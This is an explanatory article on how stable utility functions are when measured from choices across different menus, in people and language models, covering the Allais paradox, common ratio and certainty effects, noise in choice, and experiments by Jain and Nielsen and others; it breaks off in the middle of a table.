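# How Stable Elicited Utility Functions Are Across Choice Menus, in People and Language Models

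## Lotteries, utility functions and choice menus

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that a chooser prefers. Nobody can observe these numbers directly, so economists and psychologists infer them from choices. They offer a person sets of two or more options, record which option the person takes from each set, and look for numbers that would explain all the choices. Researchers now do the same with language models by listing the options in a prompt and asking which one the model prefers.

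The method assumes that a chooser's utilities don't depend on the questions asked. If they change with the options on offer, a utility function estimated in one setting may predict choices poorly in another. Researchers have debated such shifts in people since 1953, when the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that conflicts with the standard theory of choice under risk. The work on language models is much more recent and borrows most of its tools from that debate.

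### Measuring utility with lotteries

If someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, any three descending numbers can represent that ranking, so the gaps between the numbers mean nothing. To make the gaps meaningful, Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries, which are lists of prizes with the probability of each.

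The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates the procedure with these three holidays. Offer the person either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she finds the two equally good. Suppose that happens at 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4, because that is the expected utility of the lottery she regards as its equal. Expected utility is the sum of the utilities of the prizes, each multiplied by its probability:

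EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

Here that is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we had given Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4, and every new utility would equal four times the old one plus one. A utility function of this kind is fixed except for its zero and unit, like a temperature scale. So a raw difference between the numbers from two experiments may reflect only a different zero or unit. The comparison has to use something that rescaling doesn't change, such as whether Bangkok still lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

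With money, an experimenter can also hold the lottery fixed and vary the sure amount until the person is indifferent between the two. That amount is the lottery's certainty equivalent. Suppose the utility of $0 is set at 0 and that of $100 at 1. If someone regards $40 as equal to an even chance of $100 or nothing, then $40 has utility 0.5 for her, and similar questions fill in the rest of the curve. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, distinguish such valuation tasks from paired choice tasks, in which the person picks one of two lotteries. The two formats measure the same preferences in theory, but they have led researchers to opposite conclusions about the same effect.

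### The independence axiom and Allais's example

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that expected utility represents a chooser's preferences over lotteries exactly when those preferences meet four conditions. The chooser can compare any two lotteries (completeness). Her preferences do not run in circles (transitivity). No outcome is so bad that she would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its chance and however attractive the alternative prize (continuity). The fourth condition, independence, has caused most of the trouble. Take any lotteries p, q and r and any probability λ above zero. Then

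p is at least as good as q if and only if λp + (1−λ)r is at least as good as λq + (1−λ)r.

The mixture λp + (1−λ)r means playing lottery p with probability λ and lottery r otherwise. When two mixtures contain r in the same proportion, r gives no reason to favour either.

Allais doubted that people choose this way. *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty* (Jain and Nielsen, 2024) presents his example as two questions. The first is a choice between $100 million for certain (A) and a 98% chance of $500 million, with nothing otherwise (B). The second is between a 1% chance of $100 million (C) and a 0.98% chance of $500 million (D). Allais expected many people to choose A and then D.

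No expected-utility chooser can strictly prefer both. Write the amounts in millions and subtract the expected utility of the second option from that of the first:

EU(A) − EU(B) = u(100) − 0.98·u(500) − 0.02·u(0)

EU(C) − EU(D) = 0.01·u(100) − 0.0098·u(500) − 0.0002·u(0)

The second line is the first multiplied by 0.01, so the two differences have the same sign whatever the utility function. A very cautious person therefore takes A and C, and a very bold one takes B and D. In the axiom's terms, C and D are A and B, each mixed with a 99% chance of nothing.

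Economists call choosing A and then D the common ratio effect. The chooser takes a sure prize over a risky one, then switches to the riskier option when the experimenter reduces both winning probabilities by the same factor. In the related common consequence effect, the experimenter keeps the probabilities the same and replaces a prize that both options share. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example with a hundred numbered tickets, one of which is drawn at random.

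| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 and also L3 to L4. Yet within each pair the last column is the same for both options, and without it L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4. People who choose this way often explain that in the first pair, if they took L1 and drew ticket 1, they would get nothing when they could have had $2,400 for sure, while in the second pair they may well get nothing whichever option they take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) explains that both effects violate special cases of the same independence axiom.

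Two more terms describe the direction of a violation when one option is certain. In the certainty effect, the chooser takes a sure prize over a risky lottery but, after both are mixed with the same third lottery, takes the mixture that contains the risky one. In the reverse certainty effect, she first takes the risky lottery and then the mixture that contains the sure prize. The common ratio effect is the certainty effect when the third lottery pays nothing. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who made the term "certainty effect" famous, used it to mean that people give extra weight to outcomes they consider certain, which was their explanation for the choices. Jain and Nielsen use it for the pattern of choices, as the later sections do. The pattern can occur even if the explanation is false, and how often it occurs depends heavily on the lotteries in the experiment.

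### When choice is partly random

People who face the same question twice within a short time often answer it differently, although we have assumed so far that a chooser has one answer to each question. An experimenter therefore collects choice frequencies, and needs a model of the randomness to infer utilities from them. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed value plus random noise, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total.

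The simplest version for two options is the Bradley-Terry model. If options a and b have scores s(a) and s(b), then

P(a over b) = exp(s(a)) / [exp(s(a)) + exp(s(b))]

so the log-odds of choosing a equal the difference between the scores. Take scores of 2.0 and 0.9. The difference is 1.1, the odds are about 3 to 1, and the chooser takes a about 75% of the time. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, derives the general form of this rule from noise with a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. Normally distributed noise gives the similar Thurstonian model.

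The zero point of these scores is also arbitrary, since adding 10 to both leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Betancourt shows that doubling both the scores and the noise has no effect on these probabilities either, so choice data alone cannot separate the scale of the scores from the amount of noise. Someone who cares little about a difference but answers carefully looks the same in the data as someone who cares a lot but answers carelessly. If the fitted scores are closer together in a second experiment, the chooser may value the options more equally or may only be choosing less consistently.

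With more than two options, the same rule divides the exponential of each option's score by the sum of the exponentials for all the options on offer. If a third option with a score of 2.0 is added to the example, the shares become 43%, 14% and 43%, and the odds between the first two remain 3 to 1. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, means that the odds between two options do not change when a third is added or removed. Despite the name, it is a different condition from the independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce built his 1959 theory of choice on IIA, and *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) gives the equivalence between his axiom and constant odds. Conversely, Luce showed, as *Choosing to Rank* (2018) recounts, that any model satisfying his axiom is equivalent to one in which options are chosen in proportion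 to fixed scores. Where IIA holds, a researcher can work out the choice probabilities for any smaller selection of options from those for the full list.

The standard objection to IIA involves two buses. *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013) describes a traveller who drives half the time and takes a red bus and a blue bus 25% of the time each. The buses run at the same time and offer the same service. If the blue bus goes out of service, the car must keep its 2 to 1 odds over the red bus under IIA, so the model predicts that she will drive two thirds of the time. But because she doesn't care about colour, she should replace her blue bus trips with red bus trips and still drive half the time. Betancourt instead starts with a car and one bus at even odds. Under IIA, adding an identical bus of a different colour lowers the car's share from a half to a third.

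The prediction fails because the model treats the noise in the two buses' utilities as independent, when whatever makes one bus attractive on a given morning makes the other attractive too. The traveller's values have not changed. Modellers can fix this by letting the noise be correlated, or by having the traveller choose first between car and bus and then between the two buses. A failure of IIA is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that values depend on which other options are available.

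### Menus and comparison pools

"The options on offer" can mean either a menu or a comparison pool. A menu is the set of options shown together in one question. A comparison pool is the full set of options from which a study draws its questions and to which it fits utilities. Betancourt calls these the "choice subset" and the "choice set". A study that asks about 100 outcomes two at a time has menus of two and a pool of 100, with 4,950 possible pairs.

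Choosers see changes to the menu directly, but they may not see changes to the pool of outcomes used in the study. A language model that answers every question in a fresh conversation never sees the pool, so if its fitted utilities change when researchers swap the other outcomes, the first explanation to consider is the fitting procedure. People are harder to isolate from the pool because they remember earlier questions. Betancourt warns that utilities may depend on the number of options in a menu and on the number and order of menus the chooser has seen, so extrapolating from one context to another requires care. He also points out that data from a single fixed menu cannot show how choices change when options are added or removed, which requires overlapping menus.

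### Three reasons why measured utility may differ

Two studies may give different utilities for the same chooser, or one may find a violation of expected utility that the other does not, because they asked about different regions of the space of lotteries. Jain and Nielsen quote Blavatskyy's remark that experimenters usually pick the sure payment so that most people will take it, with the result that the common ratio effect "is already pre-programmed in this setup". Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a chooser who follows prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities before weighing prizes by them, and tested 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. The common ratio effect appeared in 383 of them, or 10.5%, and in all 383 the sure prize was within 20% of the risky option's expected value. The chooser's preferences were fixed throughout, so whether a study found the effect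 would depend only on which of these combinations it used.

Random choice is a second possible reason. The Bradley-Terry chooser described earlier takes a sure prize 75% of the time because its expected utility is 1.1 units higher. Cutting both winning probabilities to a quarter of their original values shrinks the difference to 0.275. If the noise stays the same size, the safer option's share falls to 57%. Many more people then choose the riskier option, even though their expected-utility preferences haven't changed. This pattern resembles the common ratio effect.

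The remaining possibility is that the valuation itself depends on the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory describes someone who compares two cars by speed, another two by safety and a third pair by beauty, according to what stands out in each comparison. The philosopher John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described option should not vary with its alternatives. If the comparison changes how the chooser perceives the option, the description should include that change. "Nothing, having turned down a sure $2,400" is then a different outcome from plain "nothing". Describing outcomes this way keeps preferences consistent but makes measured utilities less useful, because we can infer little about an outcome's utility in one menu from its utility in another.

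If the two studies differ because each asked a selective set of questions, they should agree on any question they share, and a single fixed valuation, though perhaps not an expected-utility one, should fit the combined answers. An experimenter can detect noise by repeating an identical menu. If errors are equally likely in both directions, noise can pull a 75% majority towards 50% but cannot turn it into a minority, so Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer to test whether choices fall above or below 50%.

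To test whether valuations depend on the menu, an experimenter has to keep two options and their wording fixed while changing the other options. A shift in the odds of choosing one over the other is not enough, because the red-bus/blue-bus example shows that these odds can shift even when valuations are fixed. It is stronger evidence if an option is chosen more often after others are added. Fixed values with random noise cannot produce this, even if the noise is correlated, because whenever an option has the highest noisy value in the larger menu, it also has the highest in the smaller one.

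*Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (Ahmmed and Tuhin, 2026) reports a case of this kind in Laya-421M, a small AI model that assigns probabilities to a list of options in a single pass. The task was to classify a bank customer's question about a credit card's interest rate and annual fee. The model gave the correct category, card terms, a probability of 0.91 and the category for finding cash machines 0.03. Adding five rewordings of the cash-machine category lowered card terms to 0.17 and raised the original cash-machine option to 0.58. If the scores had stayed fixed and each rewording had scored the same as the original, card terms would have fallen only to about 0.79. Laya-421M processes all the options together, so the rewordings changed the scores of the existing options. Ahmmed and Tuhin contrast it with Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD, which scores each option separately, so added duplicates take a share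 of the total probability but leave the existing scores unchanged. Researchers can check directly whether scores have changed only when they have access to a model's internal scores. With people, and with models that return only an answer, they have to work from the choices.

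## Where among possible lotteries the certainty effect appears

Most experiments on the certainty effect have used very similar lotteries. This is easy to see in the probability triangle, or Marschak-Machina triangle, a diagram that shows every possible lottery over three fixed prizes as a point.

### The probability triangle

Two probabilities are enough to describe a lottery over a low, a middle and a high prize, because all three add up to one. These lotteries form a triangle when the probability of the low prize is on the horizontal axis and the probability of the high prize is on the vertical. The middle prize for certain is the point (0, 0), at the right-angled corner. The low prize for certain is (1, 0), at the bottom right, and the high prize for certain is (0, 1), at the top. Lotteries that never give the middle prize lie on the long sloping side, and lotteries that can give any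 of the three lie inside the triangle.

Lotteries that an expected-utility chooser finds equally good lie on a straight line. All of her lines are parallel, with slope

[u(middle) − u(low)] / [u(high) − u(middle)]

The slope of a chooser's indifference lines is the extra chance of the high prize she needs for each extra point of risk of the low one, so more cautious people have steeper lines. Mixing two lotteries with the low prize moves both points towards the bottom-right corner by the same proportion, so the line joining them gets shorter but keeps its slope. A chooser whose indifference lines are steeper than this joining line will therefore take the safer option before and after mixing, and one whose indifference lines are shallower will take the riskier option both times.

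Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 experiment used prizes of $0, $3,000 and $4,000. People first chose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. In the triangle, the first pair is (0, 0) and (0.2, 0.8), and the second is (0.75, 0) and (0.8, 0.2). The line joining each pair has a slope of 4. Jain and Nielsen report that 80% took the sure $3,000 in the first question. In the second, people typically preferred the 20% chance of $4,000. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) reports that the raw data have been lost, so nobody can now count how many individuals switched in each direction.

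None of these four points lies inside the triangle, and later experimenters mostly tested lotteries near them. Jain and Nielsen note that about a third of the papers in a recent survey used exactly Kahneman and Tversky's parameters. Most studies with a sure option compared it only with lotteries on the long side, and few compared it with a lottery that could pay any of the three prizes.

The choice of lotteries limits which violations an experimenter can find. A person can show the certainty effect only if she takes the sure amount in the first question, and the reverse certainty effect only if she takes the gamble. If 80% of people take the sure amount, at most 80% can show the certainty effect and at most 20% can show the reverse. This is why Pavlo Blavatskyy called the effect "pre-programmed" in the usual experiments. In an experiment he published in 2010, he offered 93 people a 75% chance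 of $40 against each of five sure amounts, and also asked about the same options with both probabilities divided by three. The counts below come from data that Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann compiled.

| Sure amount | Took it over the gamble | Certainty effect | Reverse certainty effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 | 85 | 14 | 6 |
| $30 | 67 | 9 | 23 |
| $25 | 39 | 19 | 32 |
| $20 | 24 | 12 | 36 |
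| $15 | 8 | 5 | 31 |

The certainty effect was the more common violation only at $35, a sure amount that nearly everyone preferred to the gamble. An experiment using only that amount would have confirmed Allais's prediction. However, the number of people who could show each violation doesn't fully explain the pattern. At $30, only 9 of the 67 people who took the sure amount switched, compared with 23 of the 26 who took the gamble.

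### What 143 experiments found

Blavatskyy and colleagues reanalysed 14,909 pairs of choices from 39 articles, covering 143 versions of the common ratio experiment. They found the standard effect in 85 versions (59.4%), no effect in 43 (30.1%) and the reverse in 15 (10.5%). A version counts as showing the standard effect if significantly more people switched from the safer option to the riskier one than the other way, even if most participants obeyed expected utility.

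Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko had earlier applied the same method to the common consequence effect, the version of Allais's paradox with the hundred numbered tickets, in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022). They found the standard pattern in 38 of 81 experiments, no effect in 27 and the reverse in 16, and called the effect "a fragile empirical finding".

Blavatskyy and colleagues used a regression to test which design features affected the four possible pairs of answers: safer twice, riskier twice, and a switch in either direction. The common ratio, the factor by which both winning probabilities are scaled down, had the strongest influence. Each 0.1 reduction in it raised the probability of the common ratio pattern by about 5 percentage points. Lowering it from 0.25, the median in the data and the value Kahneman and Tversky used, to Allais's original 0.01 would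 add about 13 points.

How the lotteries were described also mattered. People were about 21 percentage points more likely to show the pattern when they read plain probabilities than when they saw frequencies or two-stage gambles. An experiment by Leland, Schneider and Wilcox, published in 2019 and included in the data, illustrates both influences. They used Kahneman and Tversky's first question at a hundredth of the stakes, $30 for sure against an 80% chance of $40. The table shows how many of the 137 people switched from the safer option to the riskier one.

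| Both probabilities multiplied by | Plain probabilities | Frequency format |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 24 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 36 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 54 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 87 | 41 |

No more than 7 people switched the other way in any of these eight versions. The prizes and the first question were the same throughout, yet the share of people violating expected utility in the predicted direction ranged from 2% to 64%. Random error, which matters more as the ratio shrinks, may explain some of the rise down each column. The gap between the columns is harder to explain by random error, unless the format changes how many mistakes people make.

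The effect of prize size depended on whether the experimenter paid the prizes. With imaginary prizes, making the top prize ten times larger raised the probability of the pattern by about 2.5 percentage points. With real prizes, the same increase lowered it by about 12 points, mostly because more people answered both questions consistently. The estimate for real prizes is less reliable because it was no longer statistically significant once Blavatskyy and colleagues allowed results from the same country to be correlated.

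The gap between the prizes mattered less, though people were more likely to show the common ratio pattern when the sure prize was close to the top prize. Raising the sure prize from half of the top prize to three quarters, the ratio in Kahneman and Tversky's question, adds an estimated 4 points or so in the regression.

Kahneman and Tversky's question therefore combined several features that favour the effect: large imaginary prizes, plain probabilities and a sure prize not far below the top one. The figure of 59.4% also depends on the designs that researchers happened to choose. Blavatskyy and colleagues accept that it could count as strong evidence against expected utility, but they reserve judgement because other designs would have produced a different figure. Selective publication is less of a worry, because many of the 39 articles were about other subjects, such as smoking, drug use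 or politicians' decisions, and included a common ratio question only in passing.

The reanalysis could not cover the interior of the triangle. Blavatskyy and colleagues left out experiments whose lotteries all lay inside the triangle, experiments without a sure option, and experiments whose lowest prize was not zero.

### Forty-five lotteries against a sure $20

Jain and Nielsen designed their experiment to fill this gap. They fixed the prizes at $10, $20 and $30 and spread 45 lotteries evenly over the triangle, most of them in the interior. In each question, participants chose between one of these lotteries and $20 for sure. Some lotteries were clearly attractive and others clearly poor, so every participant was likely to prefer the lottery in some questions and the sure amount in others.

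They then mixed both options with $10 for certain, the lowest prize, keeping a weight of 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25 on the original options. Suppose the original choice is between $20 for certain and a 60% chance of $30, with $10 otherwise. At a weight of 0.50, it becomes a choice between a 50% chance of $20 and a 30% chance of $30, again with $10 otherwise. Anyone who obeys independence chooses the same way at all three weights as in the original choice.

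The main version had 118 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Each answered 17 randomly selected questions in the unmixed form and in all three mixtures, for a total of 68 choices. In about half of these questions, a lottery close to a sure $20 replaced the sure amount, as described below. The questions appeared one at a time in random order, and Jain and Nielsen paid each participant for one randomly selected choice.

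Participants violated independence in 25% of the paired choices that involved a sure $20. They switched in 15% of cases after taking the $20 in the unmixed question, and in 39% of cases after taking the lottery. Two thirds of all violations were therefore reverse certainty effects, in which participants switched from the lottery to the safer option. For 81% of participants, the violation rate was higher after choosing the lottery than after choosing the safer option. The most common type of participant never switched after choosing the safer option and switched a third of the time after choosing the lottery.

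In 584 of the 997 sets of four linked answers that began with a sure $20, the participant chose the same way all four times. The most common violation, with 72 cases, was to take the lottery in the unmixed question and the safer option in all three mixtures. The pattern that best matches Allais's explanation, taking the $20 when it is certain and the riskier option in every mixture, occurred 29 times. In about three quarters of the sets with a violation, the participant switched at least once between mixtures, where no option was certain. Allais, by contrast, had expected people to follow expected utility when both options were far from certain.

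Reverse violations may have been more common only because the questions in which people took the lottery were harder. People switch more often when they are nearly indifferent, and cautious people strongly preferred few of the lotteries in the triangle to $20. Jain and Nielsen couldn't directly measure how strong each person's preference was, so they used the share of participants who chose the more popular option in each unmixed question. A share near 50% suggests that people were nearly indifferent, and a share near 100% suggests that the choice was easy. They then compared the rate of certainty-effect violations in questions where most people took the $20 with the rate of reverse violations in questions where most people took the lottery. If people maximized expected utility but made random mistakes, the two rates should be equal when the majorities are the same size, but reverse violations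 were still more common.

This control is imperfect because an even split can mean either that everyone was close to indifferent or that half the participants strongly preferred one option and half the other. The control still makes it unlikely that near-indifference explains the whole difference between 15% and 39%, but it doesn't show how much of each figure is error.

Jain and Nielsen also checked whether their result depended on exact certainty, on mixing with the lowest prize, or on the absence of a zero prize. To test the role of certainty, they replaced the sure $20 with a lottery that paid $20 with 90% probability and $10 or $30 with 5% probability each. Violations fell from 25% to 22%, and participants were still more than three times as likely to switch after choosing the riskier option. If certainty had caused the violations, removing it should have reduced them more.

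In the second check, 147 new participants chose between options mixed with a lottery that gave each of the three prizes an equal chance, which moved the options towards the centre of the triangle and away from its bottom-right corner. The third check tested other researchers' suggestion that people in Allais's example are avoiding the chance of nothing rather than seeking certainty. It was run online with 126 people, who could win $0, $10 or $20 and received a separate $10 fee for taking part. Because the pandemic had forced this version online, Jain and Nielsen also repeated the original experiment online with 95 people. The violation rates for questions with an exactly certain option were as follows.

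| Version | Participants | After choosing the sure amount | After choosing the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, in the laboratory | 118 | 15% | 39% |
| Mixing with the central lottery | 147 | 14% | 37% |
| Zero prize, online | 126 | 19% | 33% |
| Original, repeated online | 95 | 29% | 24% |

The last row shows the opposite pattern. In the online repeat, people violated independence more often after choosing the sure $20, although with the near-certain option the rates were 19% after the safer choice and 26% after the riskier one. Jain and Nielsen suggest that people decide more carelessly online. They still found more reverse violations after controlling for strength of preference, but the difference was smaller. Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because the zero-prize version was also online and gave the usual result. Reverse violations therefore seem common in this triangle,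 but the evidence that they outnumber certainty-effect violations is weaker when the alternative is exactly certain.

These results are compatible with Kahneman and Tversky's, whose two questions used only four points on the edges of the triangle, because Jain and Nielsen's result mostly concerns the rest of it. A researcher would infer a strong attraction to certainty from fitting a model of choice to those two questions, but nearly the opposite from fitting it to the 45 lotteries, even if the same people had answered both sets.

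### Confidence and exact certainty

Lucia (2023), in *What Drives Violations of the Independence Axiom?*, repeated this kind of test online with 300 people and asked them after each choice to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The prizes were $1, $7 and $20. Each participant compared a sure $7 with 17 lotteries and then faced 51 mixed versions of those comparisons. Lucia mixed the options with a sure $1 in one group and with a lottery that paid $1 nine times out of ten in a second. In a third group, he alternated between $1 and $20 so that the options did not all end up in one corner of the triangle.

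Certainty-effect violations made up 36%, 30% and 46% of all violations of the unmixed choices in the three groups. These shares depend partly on how many people took the sure $7, so Lucia looked separately at the comparisons in which between 30% and 70% did. Reverse violations were more common in all of them. This supports Jain and Nielsen's laboratory result with different prizes and an online sample, although the third group was almost evenly split.

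People were more likely to obey independence when they were confident and when they decided quickly. They were also more likely to choose the lottery over the sure $7 when they were unsure. Together these tendencies would produce the excess of reverse violations, because a hesitant person would choose the lottery over the sure $7, then choose the safer option in one of the mixtures. Lucia did not manipulate confidence, so a difficult comparison might cause both the hesitation and the inconsistency.

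He also asked whether an option with a certain outcome makes violations more likely in either direction. For each of the 17 comparisons, he tested whether expected utility with random mistakes fitted the choices as well as models that allow exceptions at or near certainty. Allowing exceptions improved the fit in all 17 comparisons in the group that mixed with $1, in 12 in the second group, and in only one in the group with alternating mixtures. So most of the apparent importance of certainty disappeared when the other options were no longer concentrated in the same corner.

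Other evidence suggests that exact certainty does matter to some people. Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, gave 76 students at the University of California, San Diego, gambles that paid a smaller prize X with probability p and a larger prize Y otherwise. For each gamble, they found the chance q of winning Y, with nothing otherwise, that the student considered equally good. If the utility of nothing is 0, expected utility requires

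p·u(X) + (1−p)·u(Y) = q·u(Y)

and therefore

q = 1 − p·[1 − u(X)/u(Y)]

This is a straight line in p whatever the shape of the utility function. If $10 has half the utility of $30, q falls steadily from 1 to 0.5 as p rises from 0 to 1. In a triangle with prizes of nothing, X and Y, Andreoni and Sprenger's lotteries move down the vertical side towards the corner where the middle prize is certain. Common ratio questions do not reach this part of the triangle.

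The experiment used eight values of p and three pairs of prizes. Up to p = 0.75, the average answers lay close to a straight line. With prizes of $10 and $30, extending that line to p = 1 gives a q of about 48%, but the actual average was 54%, so the students valued a sure $10 more highly than their other answers implied. The average was even slightly higher than for a 95% chance of $10 and a 5% chance of $30, although that gamble is better because it pays at least $10 and sometimes $30. The departure from a straight line was smaller with prizes of $30 and $50, and did not appear with $10 and $50.

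This bend appeared in the answers of 29 of the 76 students (38%), who, for at least one pair of prizes, valued the sure smaller prize more than the gamble with a 5% chance of something better. The answers of the other 62% followed a straight line up to certainty. Andreoni and Sprenger think fewer people would make this error if they chose directly between the two options. The students instead compared each option with a list of other gambles, and their preference is inferred from the two lists.

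Errors of this kind concern monotonicity, a more basic principle than independence, which says that a lottery with better chances is a better lottery. *Ever since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) tested all the axioms of expected utility on the same people. Its 2021 working-paper version reports that most participants' departures from independence were statistically significant, but minor compared with their departures from monotonicity or from a complete and transitive ordering. If that is right, a theory that relaxes only independence doesn't account for the larger departures.

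Andreoni and Sprenger's result is harder to reconcile with Jain and Nielsen's near-certainty check, in which a 10% risk made little difference to the violation rate. The two experiments approached the certain prize from different directions and measured different things. Both results could hold if about four in ten people place extra value on complete certainty, and the more numerous violations of independence elsewhere in the triangle have another cause.

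### Cautious expected utility

These findings matter most for theories built around the certainty effect, such as cautious expected utility, which Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, David Dillenberger and Pietro Ortoleva proposed in 2015 and which cannot produce the reverse pattern. Many other alternatives to expected utility, including later versions of prospect theory, can produce either pattern if the researcher chooses suitable parameters.

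In this theory the chooser is unsure which of several utility functions is right for her. She calculates a lottery's certainty equivalent under each one and uses the lowest. A sure $20 is worth $20 under every function, so her caution lowers the value of lotteries but not of sure amounts. The $20 loses this advantage when it becomes only one possible outcome of a lottery, and she may then switch to the riskier option.

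The central axiom, negative certainty independence, replaces the full independence axiom with a weaker one. For any lotteries p and q, any sure amount x and any probability λ,

if p is at least as good as x, then λp + (1−λ)q is at least as good as λx + (1−λ)q.

The axiom applies only when the chooser likes the lottery at least as much as the sure amount. If she prefers the lottery, she must stay with it after mixing, so the theory rules out the reverse certainty effect. The theory allows the certainty effect because a chooser who prefers the sure amount may choose either option after mixing.

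Jain and Nielsen's participants departed from this rule in 39% of the cases to which it applied, and followed independence far more often in cases where the theory allowed them to violate it. Some of these departures must be mistakes, since a cautious chooser who occasionally errs will also produce a few reverse violations. But mistakes alone do not explain why reverse violations remained more frequent after the control for strength of preference. Lucia's confidence ratings also count against the reasoning behind the axiom. Those who proposed the axiom summarise it as advice to take the risk-free option when in doubt, but his participants were more inclined to take the lottery when unsure.

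The theory may still describe some people, such as the students who overvalued a sure $10 in Andreoni and Sprenger's experiment, and some questions, such as Kahneman and Tversky's. Across the whole triangle, however, it rules out the more common violation and allows the rarer one. In 2020 Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva published a model that uses the opposite axiom, positive certainty independence. Under this axiom, a person who prefers the sure amount must still prefer the safer option after mixing. The model fits the majority of the violations in Jain and Nielsen's laboratory data but rules out the remaining third, which are certainty effects. Many participants showed both kinds of violation.

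## How random variation in choice can create or hide the effect

Some of the switches in these experiments must be mistakes. In common ratio questions, mistakes usually don't produce the certainty effect and its reverse equally often, because reducing both winning probabilities makes the options in the second question closer in value than those in the first. Researchers therefore usually can't compare how often the two patterns occur and ignore the noise.

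### How equal noise produces unequal switching

Let option A be a sure prize x, and option B a chance p of a larger prize y. Option C is a chance r of x, and option D is a chance r·p of y. With the utility of nothing set at 0, an expected-utility chooser's preference for A over B has the size

d = u(x) − p·u(y)

As in Allais's example, scaling multiplies this difference by r, so she still prefers C to D, but only by r·d. Suppose that noise of the same size affects both answers. In the Bradley-Terry model, her log-odds of choosing A over B are d, and her log-odds of choosing C over D are r·d.

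If d = 2 and r = 0.25, the log-odds that she chooses A are 2, or odds of about 7.4 to 1, so she chooses A 88% of the time. The log-odds that she chooses C are 0.5, or odds of about 1.6 to 1, so she chooses C 62% of the time. If the two errors are independent, she chooses A and then D in about 33% of pairs (0.88 × 0.38), and B and then C in about 7% (0.12 × 0.62). The table also gives the results for d = −2, when she prefers the gamble just as strongly.

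| Pair of answers | d = 2 | d = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safer option twice (A, C) | 55% | 5% |
| Common ratio pattern (A, D) | 33% | 7% |
| Reverse pattern (B, C) | 7% | 33% |
| Riskier option twice (B, D) | 5% | 55% |

This chooser appears to violate independence in two out of five pairs, although her preferences obey it exactly. Whether she seems to show the common ratio effect or its reverse depends only on whether the experimenter made the sure prize attractive. At d = 0, she would show the effect in 25% of pairs and its reverse in another 25%.

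The gap between 33% and 7% is 26 points, the same as the fall from 88% to 62%. The share of A-then-D answers minus the share of B-then-C answers always equals the share choosing A minus the share choosing C, even if the errors are correlated. Counting switches in each direction therefore protects against this bias no better than comparing the shares choosing A and C.

Noise can also hide a real effect. Suppose a chooser distorts small probabilities in a way that makes D more attractive, so that with d = −2 her second difference is −0.7 instead of −0.5. She leans towards the common ratio effect, but she chooses A only 12% of the time and C 33% of the time, so she shows the common ratio pattern in 8% of pairs and the reverse in 29%.

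All this assumes the noise stays the same size when the probabilities fall. If it shrank in proportion to r, the two choice shares would be equal and there would be no bias.

### Asking for valuations instead

Ballinger and Wilcox discussed this problem in 1997, and Loomes in 2005. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, argue that because of it, most of the existing evidence can be interpreted in two ways. They distinguish the common ratio effect, a pattern in choices, from a common ratio preference, the underlying taste that might cause it.

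The problem is worse when people in a group have different tastes. Suppose half of a group prefer A and C, and half prefer B and D, so that everyone obeys expected utility. If those who prefer A and C answer only the second question at random, and those who prefer B and D answer only the first at random, 75% will choose A and 25% will choose C. That would be a strange coincidence of errors. But even if everyone errs at least as often on the scaled-down question as on the first, the share choosing C can be as low as half the share choosing A. Kahneman and Tversky's original figures, 80% for A and 35% for C, fall just outside that range.

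McGranaghan and colleagues propose asking each person for two valuations. The first is the sure amount she finds as good as a chance p of $30. The second is the amount for which a chance r of winning it is as good to her as a chance r·p of $30. Expected utility requires the two amounts to be equal, while a common ratio preference makes the second higher. If errors push each stated amount up as much as down on average, they cancel out in the mean, even when they are larger for one question.

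The experiment had 900 online participants. Each faced one value of r (0.2, 0.4 or 0.6) and five values of p between 0.1 and 0.9. They gave their valuations through price lists, in which a person chooses between one fixed option and a series of rising amounts. Her valuation is the point where she switches. A second set of lists fixed the smaller prize and varied the larger one. The table gives the average second valuation minus the average first, from the 2022 version of McGranaghan and colleagues' online appendix. The difference that prospect theory predicts follows each figure.

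| Chance of $30 (p) | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −$1.55 (predicted $4.76) | −$0.63 ($4.69) | −$0.49 ($3.15) |
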